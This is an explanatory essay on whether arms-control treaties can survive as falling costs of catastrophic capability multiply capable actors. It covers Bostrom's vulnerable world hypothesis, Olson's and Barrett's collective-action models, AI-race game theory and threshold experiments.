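# Falling costs of catastrophic capability, and whether treaties can cope with many capable actors

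## The argument: cheaper destruction means more parties to every agreement

States have long tried to contain dangerous technology by agreeing not to build, test, spread or use it. Nuclear weapons are the best-known subject of such agreements, and few states have them, partly because they are so hard to make. Other means of mass destruction may not stay hard to make. As computing, AI methods and DNA synthesis get cheaper, more states could become able to cause a global catastrophe, and eventually small groups or individuals could too. An agreement that works among a handful of governments might not work among hundreds or millions of actors.

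The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by asking what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in September 1933, annoyed by a newspaper report that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". In Bostrom's version, Szilard has the same idea, then realizes that a bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular arrangement.

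In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard cannot keep his discovery secret for long. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If he tells them nothing, they continue their research and discover it themselves. Even if he and Einstein get the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the physicists who lose their field will wonder why, some will work it out, and scientists abroad will make the same discovery. A government could seize batteries and ban glass, but shards would remain for years, and no civilization can do without metal. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists, and people who are vengeful or merely curious destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, brutal policing and constant surveillance eventually bring the destruction under control. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and the explosions stop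 only when the survivors are too poor and scattered to build another bomb.

History went differently because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the "fissile" materials that can sustain a chain reaction, and both are very difficult to produce. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the United States had spent about $1.89 billion on its bomb programme by the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. About 84 per cent went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that made the fissile material, and 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb. The energy itself would have been a minor expense. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion, bought as electricity at wholesale prices, would cost something like $50,000. Bombs were expensive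 because fissile material was so hard to make, a fortunate obstacle that nobody in 1933 could have foreseen.

Eight decades after the first nuclear weapons were built, nine states own them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. Bostrom knows of no reason to think that any non-state group has ever had a nuclear weapon. A government can identify all nine owners, monitor them and negotiate with them, but in the easy-nukes world it could not even identify every owner.

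### Who counts, and what a treaty can do about them

A *capable actor* is a state, group or person able to cause a global catastrophe with means it has or could get. This includes rich states that could build a nuclear arsenal within several years but have chosen not to, so capable actors in the nuclear case outnumber the nine states that have nuclear weapons.

*Capability cost* is the money, skill and time that an actor needs to reach a fixed level of destructive ability. It differs from the price of a weapon. Brookings puts the average cost of the first four atomic devices at $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. Nielsen cites another Brookings estimate, of $4.9 million in the same dollars, for the B83, a later American bomb up to about eighty times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. That is about a thousandth of the price, but it applies to a country that already has the reactors,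 enrichment plants and weapons laboratories. A newcomer has to pay for those first, so the price of a later American bomb is a poor guide to the newcomer's capability cost.

Treaties are the usual way to restrain capable actors. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and a party is a state that has consented to the treaty and for which it is in force. So cults, companies and graduate students cannot be parties. Once such actors can obtain a technology, a treaty can restrain them only through the governments of the places where they live, and each of those governments must be willing and able to police them. Cheaper destruction therefore means an agreement needs more states as parties, both because more states become dangerous themselves and because dangerous people might be working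 inside the borders of more states.

A good treaty of this kind provides safety from global catastrophe. That safety is a *public good*, a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did not help provide it. *Free riding* means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. People can provide public goods by giving something up, as when they volunteer to defend their country, or by holding back, as when they limit pollution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats both as forms of the same difficulty. Arms limits require holding back, since each state forgoes a weapon it might have liked to own, and each has some temptation to leave the restraint to others. A *defector* is an actor that breaks an agreement, or refuses to join it, and does what it forbids.

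Catastrophic technology differs somewhat from the textbook case of free riding, in which a single defector does little damage. If every factory but one cuts its smoke, the air is still nearly clean. With an engineered plague, however, one defector may undo the restraint of all the rest. Some defectors are also not free riders. A free rider wants the safety a treaty provides without contributing to it, so a better bargain might win it over. A person who wants the catastrophe does not value that safety, so there is nothing to offer him.

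### Dangers from the many and dangers from the few

Bostrom includes this difference in motive in his account of what makes a civilization vulnerable. He starts from the "semi-anarchic default condition", his term for roughly the world as it is. States cannot watch their people closely enough to stop every determined plotter. They also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments have the usual human range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

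A *Type-1 vulnerability* exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people no punishment would deter from using it, makes devastation extremely likely. The model case is easy nukes. Almost no bomb-maker could bring down civilization alone, because that would mean carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities. Individually, then, these people are not quite capable actors, but hundreds of them would each destroy a city without needing to coordinate, and the catastrophe would be their combined effect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion.

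Bostrom argues that reducing the number of people willing to destroy civilization would lower the risk surprisingly little. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would require one willing destroyer, a hundred or ten thousand before civilization fell. If each factor of ten is about equally likely, halving the number of willing destroyers prevents collapse only in the narrow range of cases where the old number was just enough and the new one is too few. Bostrom puts the resulting cut in risk at perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. By the same logic, halving the number of people with the *ability* would do equally little. But that number can change by many factors of ten, from a few governments to anyone who owns a battery, while it is hard to see how malice could shrink on anything like that scale.

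A *Type-2a vulnerability* exists when powerful actors can devastate civilization and, under the same default condition, have incentives to do so, even without apocalyptic motives. Bostrom's illustration is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, above all on submarines, that would survive an attack and retaliate, so neither stood to gain much by striking first. Bostrom imagines that the submarines had instead been easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could wreck other nuclear weapons at a distance, and that no one could detect a launch in time. The side that struck first would destroy the other and would survive, or might at least expect to survive, more or less intact. Each government would know that the other had this incentive, and would be afraid to wait. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could have the same structure if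 the leading developer had to either launch an unsafe system or surrender its lead to a more reckless rival.

The actors in a Type-2a case are few, perhaps two superpowers or a handful of states, and their motives are ordinary. Arms control exists for this situation. The parties know who the others are, all would rather survive, and a change of attitude in a few governments could make a large difference. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would worry people much less if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Treaties fit Type-1 cases far worse, for the reasons already given about parties and motives.

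A technology can change category over time. Bostrom notes that a new means of destruction might at first require specialized equipment and expertise, so an average person might not master it for several years. During those years an agreement might have to cover only a few laboratories and the states that host them, but later the same agreement would have to restrain everyone.

How far a technology can spread before it becomes a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how much harm each use does. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. In "moderately easy nukes", the team builds a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons. This would make a well-funded terrorist group, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 or Al-Qaeda in 2001, much more dangerous, but most cities would probably escape, and the threat might not extend to civilization itself. In "moderately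 easy bio-doom", the team produces a biological agent that kills billions after one release. Only one team anywhere would have to succeed, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably be gone within a few years. The vulnerability can therefore arise when moderate harm is extremely easy or when extreme harm is only moderately easy, so the number of capable actors is not very informative without an estimate of the harm each could do.

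### Four premises

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, restated this worry in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He is mostly concerned with the skill that large-scale destruction requires. He argues that it takes both motive and ability, and that few people now have both, since a person able to release a plague probably has long training, a stable character and a promising career to lose. An AI system that could guide an untrained person through the work would give the ability to people who have only the motive. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned 25 years earlier that the coming technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would "not require large facilities or rare raw materials".

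From this worry to a conclusion about treaties there is some distance to travel. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Cooperation gets harder as the number of actors who must cooperate grows.
2. Capability costs are falling.
3. Lower capability costs add capable actors.
4. Beyond some number of capable actors, treaties fail.

If all four claims are true, a treaty that works today among a few states will eventually stop working, however well drafted it is, and how long it lasts depends on how fast costs fall. But the claims are separate and need different kinds of evidence, and any of them could be false.

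The first premise goes back at least to David Hume's *Treatise* of 1739–40, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hume argues that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people, he says, will never manage it, because each will look for a pretext to leave the burden to the rest. But Hume's thousand people have no institution to organize or compel them, and it is an open question how much of the difficulty comes from their number and how much from that lack. Even if Hume is right, the fourth premise does not follow from the first, because something can get steadily harder without ever becoming impossible.

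The second premise can be tested by measurement, though the money, skill and time required need not fall together. The third premise can be false even if the second is true. If an actor still needs one input that a few suppliers control, reducing the other requirements may not increase the number of capable actors.

Fourth, a treaty might survive many capable actors if hardly any of them wanted to defect. Amodei considers this the best objection to his position. A biological attack may well infect the attacker, offers little to someone with military fantasies, and could take months of patient work, which is more than most disturbed people can sustain. He still calls this "very flimsy protection", because such a motive has to appear only once.

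All four also depend on the assumption that there are cheap ways to cause a catastrophe. Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis", roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view, is that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even with policing and global governance as weak as they are now. He points out that physics alone does not determine whether this is true. For instance, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it encounters. Bostrom thinks his own hypothesis is a reason to favour much stronger policing and global governance, but he regards its truth as an open question. He thinks only that nobody has grounds to be confident that it is false.

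## Why small groups cooperate more easily: Olson's theory

Hume's meadow example only sketches why numbers matter. The economist Mancur Olson built a full theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people in a large group usually will not act together to further a shared interest, even if every member is rational and all of them agree on what they want. He thought most social scientists had wrongly assumed that they would, much as one person acts for himself. His later entry *collective action* in the New Palgrave dictionary of economics (2008 edition) gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the farm lobby, and his dues are very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes, so he has no reason to pay.

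Taxation is the most persuasive evidence in the 1965 book. A state can appeal to patriotism, a common culture and everyone's need for law and order, yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions. If states have to compel citizens to pay, a private association with a million members probably can't rely on voluntary contributions either.

### What changes as a group grows

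Olson gives three reasons why larger groups do worse, and they compound. The simplest is that each member's share of the benefit shrinks. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit his effort produces for the group, and in a group of a million he gets a millionth, but he still bears the full burden of that effort.

As a group grows, defection also becomes harder to notice, in Olson's sense that one member's conduct no longer changes anyone else's costs or benefits enough to matter. Suppose ten states share a bill of $25 billion equally. If one stops paying, each of the other nine owes about $278 million more. They may well stop paying too, and because the first state can foresee this, it has some reason to keep paying. If 190 states share the same bill and one stops paying, each of the rest owes only about $0.7 million more, which is hardly worth a diplomatic dispute.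 Olson accepts that a group can help by publicizing who has paid, but he knew of no group that had done much more than improve information.

The total cost of organizing also rises as a group grows, though the cost per member may fall. Members have to find each other, bargain over who pays what, and staff whatever body they set up. The group has to cover some minimum of these costs before it gets any benefit.

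Olson supports this with research on committees. In one sample, from a large bank, the sociologist John James found that subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. This is weak evidence for a theory of free riding, because a meeting of fourteen can be slow without anyone shirking. The bank may also have chosen each group's size to suit its task, since its secretary told James that committees should be small when you expect action and larger when you want points of view.

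### When one member will act alone

In some groups none of this matters, because one member wants the good enough to pay for all of it. Let *V* be the value of the good to the whole group, *C* its total cost, and *F* the fraction of the value that goes to a particular member. That member gains by acting alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost:

*F* × *V* > *C*, or equivalently *F* > *C*/*V*.

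Suppose a worldwide system for detecting new epidemics would cost $25 billion and be worth $100 billion to a group of states. *C*/*V* is then one quarter, so a state will build the system alone if it gets more than a quarter of the benefit.

| Group | Benefit to the largest member | Its gain or loss if it pays alone | Fewest members that gain if they alone share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal states | $33.3 billion | gains $8.3 billion | 1 |
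| 10 equal states | $10 billion | loses $15 billion | 3 |
| 190 equal states | $0.53 billion | loses $24.5 billion | 48 |
| 190 states, one with half the benefit | $50 billion | gains $25 billion | 1 |

In all four groups, the system returns four dollars for every dollar spent, but only the group of three and the lopsided group of 190 can expect to get it without any agreement.

Olson calls a group *privileged* if at least one member would gain by paying the entire cost. Such a group will probably get the good, though it can still fail if several members would each gain by paying and each waits for another to go first. A group is *intermediate* if no member would pay for everything but members still notice whether the others contribute. The ten equal states are an intermediate group. They need some agreement, and Olson saw no general way to predict whether they would reach one. The economist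 Scott Barrett later tried to calculate this for treaties that countries are free to leave. A group is *latent* if one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anybody. The 190 equal states are close to this, and Olson expects a latent group to get nothing, however valuable the good would be.

A latent group can still act if it finds *selective incentives*, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether each member has contributed. Some are coercive, such as taxes backed by courts and the closed shop, under which workers have to join the union to keep their jobs. In his dictionary entry, Olson also mentions gentler examples, such as farm organizations that deduct dues from the rebates that cooperatives pay to farmers, and medical associations that attract doctors with journals and insurance. A treaty might similarly give its members trade or technology that it denies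 to outsiders.

The political scientist Russell Hardin argued in *Collective Action* (1982) that selective incentives are better at explaining how a group keeps going than how it starts, according to Wikisum's *Hardin*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the book. A union, for example, has to exist before it can impose a closed shop. States have the same difficulty. Somebody must set up and enforce the penalties, and since every party benefits from enforcement, each would rather leave it to others.

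### Why large members pay more than their share

A privileged group usually gets less of the good than would be best for it. Suppose the epidemic system consists of monitoring stations, each less useful than the one before, and one state receives half of the benefit. That state will keep building until its last dollar produces two dollars of benefit for the whole group, because its own half is then worth one dollar. The group would gain from more stations, until the last dollar produced only one dollar of benefit. A smaller state with a tenth of the benefit would build only stations that return at least ten dollars to the group for each dollar spent. The large state has already built all of those, so the small state builds nothing and still benefits from the whole network.

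Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he says he intends no moral judgement. Bargaining does little to correct it, because a large member that threatened to cut its spending would suffer more from the cut than the small members would. He suggests this might explain why large countries seemed to bear disproportionate shares of the costs of NATO and the United Nations, and why both organizations complained of being short of resources.

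The burden can instead fall on the smaller party when cooperation means holding back. Suppose two countries share a fishery, one with eight boats and the other with two. Each boat earns its country $3 million a year but depletes the stock, which costs each country $2 million. A country therefore gains $1 million from each boat it sends out, whatever the other does, although the two countries together lose $1 million. If all ten boats fish, the large country makes $4 million and the small one loses $14 million. The large country would be worse off under a complete ban, so it has no reason to lead one, and the small country bears the loss. A state that leads in a dangerous technology may be in a similar position, with a great deal to lose in a catastrophe but also the most to give up under a treaty.

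### Does size itself do the damage?

The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), argue that Olson's claim about size is either true by definition or wrong. They think the effect of size depends on whether the good costs more when more people share it. They imagine a university department that needs computer terminals at $500 each. In a department of ten, someone would have to value full access at more than $5,000 to buy a terminal for everybody. In a department of a hundred, someone would have to value it at more than $50,000, so Olson is right about goods of this kind. But a bridge costs the same however many people cross it, and defending a border costs roughly the same however many people live behind it. Extra beneficiaries of these goods don't leave less for anyone else, and each may contribute money.

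This matters for the table above, which holds the total benefit at $100 billion as the number of states rises. The comparison is fair if the same world is divided among either three governments or 190, but not if each additional state adds a benefit of its own. If early warning were worth $33.3 billion to every state, however many others shared it, any one of the 190 would gain by paying the full $25 billion.

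Large groups also have a better chance of including somebody unusually rich or unusually keen. Oliver and Marwell suppose that one computer user in a hundred would be willing and able to pay the whole fee for connecting an installation to an international network. If each user has probability *p* of being such a person, the chance of finding at least one among *n* users is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That comes to about 10 per cent for an installation with ten users, about 63 per cent for one with a hundred, and near certainty for one with a thousand. (The same arithmetic, unfortunately, applies to finding one person willing to do harm.)

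A larger group may even need fewer contributors. In another of their examples, users pool money for a $125 program, and the average user will give $5. If everyone gives the same amount, it takes 25 people. If the amounts people will give follow a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of $1, the 20 most generous people in a group of 100 can cover the price. It takes 17 in a group of 1,000 and 16 in a group of 10,000, because larger groups have more very generous people.

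These examples hold only if one member's money is as good as another's. Who contributes matters even less in vaccine research, because one successful laboratory can be enough for everybody, and a larger group has more laboratories. Quarantine is the opposite case, because the laxest country may determine whether a disease spreads. The effect of group size therefore depends partly on how members' efforts combine, which Olson mostly passed over by assuming that contributions simply add up.

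### When larger groups win

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), found that larger groups can be more effective even when members must divide the benefit among themselves. In their model, several groups compete for a prize, such as a government budget, and a group's chance of winning is its share of all groups' total effort. Each member decides how much effort to contribute, taking everyone else's effort as given.

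The result turns on how fast the cost of effort rises. If the first hour of lobbying costs a member as much as the tenth, the cost is linear, and a member whose share of the prize falls may cut back drastically. In practice the tenth hour probably hurts more, because time is limited and few people can borrow freely to fund a campaign. Esteban and Ray measure this with the elasticity of marginal cost, the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1 per cent. If *v*(*a*) is the cost of effort *a*, the elasticity is

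α = *a* *v*″(*a*) / *v*′(*a*).

For a linear cost α is 0, for a quadratic cost it is 1, and for a cubic cost it is 2.

If a group whose prize is wholly private doubles in size while the rest of the contest stays fixed, each member's share halves. With a quadratic cost of effort, each member also halves his effort, so the group's total effort is unchanged. With a cubic cost, each member cuts his effort by only about 29 per cent, so the group's total effort rises by about 41 per cent. In general, if α is always above 1, larger groups have a better chance of winning even when the prize is entirely private.

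If part of the prize is public within the group, so that each member enjoys it undiminished, a smaller α is enough. Winning chances rise with size as long as α is at least 1 − *u*, where *u* is the public part's share of what one member receives. Suppose the public part is worth $1 to each member and the private part is worth $10 in total. In a group of ten, each member gets $1 from each part, so *u* is a half and α must be at least a half. In a group of thirty, each member's private share is 33 cents, so *u* is three quarters and an α of a quarter is enough.

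Esteban and Ray also show that when the prize is wholly private, members of larger groups expect to gain less each, even if their group wins more often. They expect to gain more only when enough of the prize is public.

This is a serious correction to Olson's account of lobbies, but it applies less well to treaties against catastrophe. States that want to prevent an engineered plague are not competing with another group for a prize. More importantly, the result concerns total effort, so it assumes that some members can make up for others who do less. They cannot do so when a single defector can cause the catastrophe.

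### The smallest group that is enough

Hardin proposed a better measure than *n*, the size of the whole group. His measure, *k*, is the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain from providing the good even if nobody else helped. According to Wikisum's summary of the argument, whether a group is privileged depends on *k* and has no logical connection with *n*. The last column of the table gives *k* for each group. It is 48 for 190 equal states, but 1 for 190 states when one of them has half the benefit. Oliver and Marwell report that Hardin also proved that *k* is smaller in groups whose members differ more.

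A small *k* does not guarantee success. The older of two entries on free riding in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the subgroup also has a collective action problem, since each member would still prefer the others to contribute. Members may also resent outsiders who contribute nothing, and they cannot punish those free riders by withholding their own contributions without hurting themselves. Still, three states can bargain over these problems more easily than 48.

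Cooperation among states, then, gets harder as their number grows, but concentrating the stakes in a few of them can make up for this. The United States and Russia could together remove most of the world's nuclear warheads, whatever the other seven nuclear states did. A rich state that feared pandemics enough could pay for early warning by itself, and would have reason to do so even if 189 others paid nothing.

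One state can build a monitoring station that serves all the others, but it cannot exercise restraint on their behalf. If any one of twenty states could cause the catastrophe, all twenty have to hold back, however unequal their stakes. Falling capability costs enter Olson's theory by raising *k*, because the restraint of more states becomes necessary as a weapon gets cheaper. The number of beneficiaries and their shares of the benefit need not change, since the whole world already benefits from safety.

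A powerful state can delay this by paying or forcing others to comply. Suppose a ban on some weapon is worth $50 billion to the most exposed state and $50 billion to everyone else combined, and each capable state would give up the weapon for $2 billion. With twenty capable states, the most exposed state can pay the other nineteen a total of $38 billion, which is less than the ban is worth to it. With thirty, the payments would total $58 billion, so it would need other states to contribute. With sixty, they would total $118 billion, more than the ban is worth to all the states combined.

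Even with twenty states, $2 billion each may be too little to buy their restraint. Olson observed that when firms collude to raise prices, nearly all of them usually have to take part, because a firm that stays out can expand its sales and take the gains for itself. Each firm then has an incentive to hold out for most of the profit, so the deal often collapses. A state whose restraint is indispensable can likewise hold out for more, and every newly capable state adds another party that can do so.

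## How many countries can sustain a treaty

Olson explained why small groups cooperate more easily, but he could not say how many states are too many for a treaty. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, calculated a limit for *self-enforcing agreements*, which no party gains by leaving or breaking, even though no higher authority can compel compliance.

In his model, *N* identical countries each choose whether to cooperate, for instance by giving up a weapon, or to defect. If *z* countries cooperate, the payoffs are:

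- for a defector, *bz*
- for a cooperator, −*c* + *dz*

Here *c* is the cost of cooperating, *b* is what a defector gains from each country that cooperates, and *d* is what a cooperator gains from each, itself included. The cost *c* is greater than *d*, which is at least *b*.

Suppose *b* and *d* are both $3 billion, *c* is $4 billion, and there are only two countries. Cooperating then costs a country $4 billion and brings $3 billion to each of the two. If both cooperate, each receives $6 billion, pays $4 billion and comes out $2 billion ahead. If both defect, they get nothing. If only one cooperates, it loses $1 billion and the defector gains $3 billion. So each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and both miss out on the $2 billion. This is a *prisoners' dilemma*, in which every party has reason to defect although all would be better off if all cooperated.

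### Punishments that nobody would carry out

States deal with each other repeatedly, so they can threaten to punish a defector later. The harshest threat is "Grim", under which every state cooperates until one defects, and then all defect for ever. If governments care enough about the future, this threat deters defection in a group of any size. That would mean 200 states could sustain almost any worthwhile treaty, which they plainly can't do in practice.

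Barrett's explanation is that countries would not carry out the threat to defect for ever if one of them defected. Every country, including those that kept their word, would be better off forgiving the defector. Diplomats can reopen talks whenever they like, so a government tempted to defect can expect forgiveness.

A believable punishment has to leave the punishers at least as well off as forgiveness would. Barrett therefore uses a milder strategy, "Getting-Even". A country that defects for one period must then cooperate for one period while all the others defect. During that period each punisher pays nothing and receives *b* from the one country making amends. If the punishers forgave it and went straight back to full cooperation, each would receive −*c* + *dN*. They will go through with the punishment only if

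*b* ≥ −*c* + *dN*, or equivalently *N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*.

The reward for punishing is *b* whatever the group's size, but the punishers' loss from suspending the treaty grows with every member. Past a certain size they would rather forgive, so the threat no longer deters. Leaving the punishment to a few countries does not help, because the others would still have to do their full share of cooperating but would benefit less than if everyone forgave. They would therefore argue for forgiveness.

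Barrett gives three numerical examples:

| *b* | *d* | *c* | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 |

The number of countries that can sustain a treaty varies with the payoffs, so a "small" group has no fixed size. When cooperation costs 4, even three countries are too many, because punishing a defector would give the other two only 3 each, while full cooperation would give them 5. When it costs 10, the limit is four countries, but those payoffs create the dilemma Barrett is studying only if there are six or seven, so full cooperation fails wherever the example applies. When it costs 149, the limit is high enough for 150 countries to keep the treaty, about as many as existed in 1984.

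But the treaty among 150 countries gains each member only 1, because each gives up 149 and receives 150. The formula rules out any treaty from which a country gains more than *b*. A large treaty holds only if its members would lose little by suspending it. If ten countries had the payoffs in the top row, full cooperation would give each of them 26, and they would not sacrifice that to punish one defector. Barrett concludes that the international system is worst at sustaining cooperation when the world needs it most.

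He considers the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, an example of a large treaty that added little. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one at home even if no other country had acted. The treaty still had to attract poorer countries and keep production from moving to non-members, which it did partly through trade restrictions. A treaty against global catastrophe might be worth far more to its members than the Montreal Protocol was, and in this model that makes it harder to keep.

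### Refusing to join and failing to comply

International law allows a state to refuse to join a treaty but requires it to keep any treaty it has joined.

In *On Compliance*, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states generally tend to comply with treaties. Governments lack the time to keep reassessing whether each obligation still benefits them, so officials usually follow a rule once it exists. States also negotiate treaties for years and need not sign them, so the terms already reflect their interests to some extent. They also feel bound by their word. The United States would have reacted with much more hostility to a Soviet missile defence system that breached a treaty between them than to one built when no treaty existed. Chayes and Chayes think that violations often involve no deliberate decision to cheat, and that sanctions are costly and seldom effective. But they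 offer the tendency to comply as a working assumption, because they see no way to measure it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but think it proves little, because states can choose treaties that are easy to keep. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. A better measure of cooperation is a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

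Deeper treaties need stronger threats of retaliation. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The history of arms control gives this argument some support. SALT II, a shallow agreement between the superpowers, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its parties repeatedly broke it. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that members of the international whaling convention complied fully with their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

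Barrett asks what would happen if Chayes and Chayes were entirely right about compliance and every state kept the treaties it signed. In his model, states first decide whether to sign, then the signatories choose their policy together, and finally each outsider chooses its own. Suppose five countries have the payoffs of the earlier example, in which *b* and *d* are $3 billion and *c* is $4 billion. Two sign and cooperate, gaining $2 billion each, while the other three stay out and gain $6 billion each. None of the three will join, because a third signatory would gain only $5 billion. Neither signatory will leave, because the other would then stop cooperating too and both would gain nothing. If all five had cooperated, each would have gained $11 billion.

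So perfect compliance would not produce a universal treaty. When *b* equals *d*, it doesn't even raise the limit. A signatory that cheats can do no more damage than it would have done as an outsider, so a treaty that can deter countries from leaving can also deter them from cheating. Barrett agrees with Downs and colleagues that states rarely achieve full cooperation, but thinks they may be wrong to blame weak enforcement among members, because the greater problem may be that some states never join.

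### When defection could be suicidal

All of this assumes that a state can gain by defecting. A state that expected its own weapon to destroy it would have no reason to build one, even without a treaty. In more realistic cases, defecting could benefit a state but also risks ruining everybody, including that state.

Writers on AI disagree about what kind of game this creates. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race to build artificial general intelligence is a prisoners' dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather hold back if its rival does, but would rather race if its rival races. The outcome is therefore stable whether both hold back or both race.

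Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model an AI race between two states and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A simplified version of their model shows why the severity of a catastrophe matters. Let a safe victory be worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, and let a catastrophe be worth −*C* to each state. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer is sure to finish ahead, with an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*C*. This is more than 0.5 only if *C* is less than about 2.3.

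A state will therefore pause if it trusts its rival to pause and thinks catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. But if the rival races anyway, the 15 per cent risk exists whatever the state does, and pausing only gives up the prize, so the state does better to race. The states no longer have an incentive to exploit each other's restraint, but each must still believe that the other will pause.

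In the full model, a state that is behind may race even while the leader pauses, because the pause gives it a chance to catch up. The pressure to race is strongest when the two are level. Roussel and colleagues limit the model to two states because, they argue, few places have the computing infrastructure and talent for superintelligence. If costs fell far enough, more than two states would be capable of building it, and more of them might be close to level.

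In theory, a large enough danger can eliminate free riding. In a *weakest-link problem*, the result for all depends on whoever does least. If any one of 190 states could destroy the world by defecting, none could defect and still benefit from the restraint of the other 189. Barrett's limit would not apply, because his formula assumes that one country's departure harms the others only a little. All 190 might hold back, provided that each understood the danger and trusted the rest to understand it. This condition is hard to meet, because a government that badly underestimates how bad a catastrophe would be still has reason to defect, and having more governments makes it more likely that one will make this mistake.

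### Experiments with a catastrophic threshold

Climate economists have studied the same question because warming might suddenly become disastrous beyond some threshold. If countries know exactly where the threshold lies, and crossing it would be much worse than the cost of staying below it, "nature herself enforces" the agreement (Barrett 2013, *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*), because each country can see that its own shortfall would bring on the disaster. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, a small shortfall only makes disaster slightly more likely, and countries are again tempted to free ride.

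Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips costing 10 cents each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15. Before choosing, each student proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge of how much they would contribute.

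In half of the groups, everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per student. Giving that fair share cost a student €6. If the other nine had given theirs, the tenth could either spend the same or lose €15. In the remaining groups, a computerized spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips after the students had given theirs. Some groups also didn't know how large the loss would be.

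| What the students knew beforehand | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average number of chips per group |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Threshold of 150, loss of €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the size of the disaster did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. On average, students who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others but gave about half as much. Among the 200 students who knew the threshold, two of the 20 groups still failed, each because a single student gave much less than promised.

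The rules of the game imply a limit on how uncertain the threshold can be before giving stops paying. An expensive chip costs the giver 95 cents, after the 5 cents that come back. If the threshold could be anywhere within a range of *R* chips, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the giver. Giving it pays only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, so *R* can be no more than 15.8.

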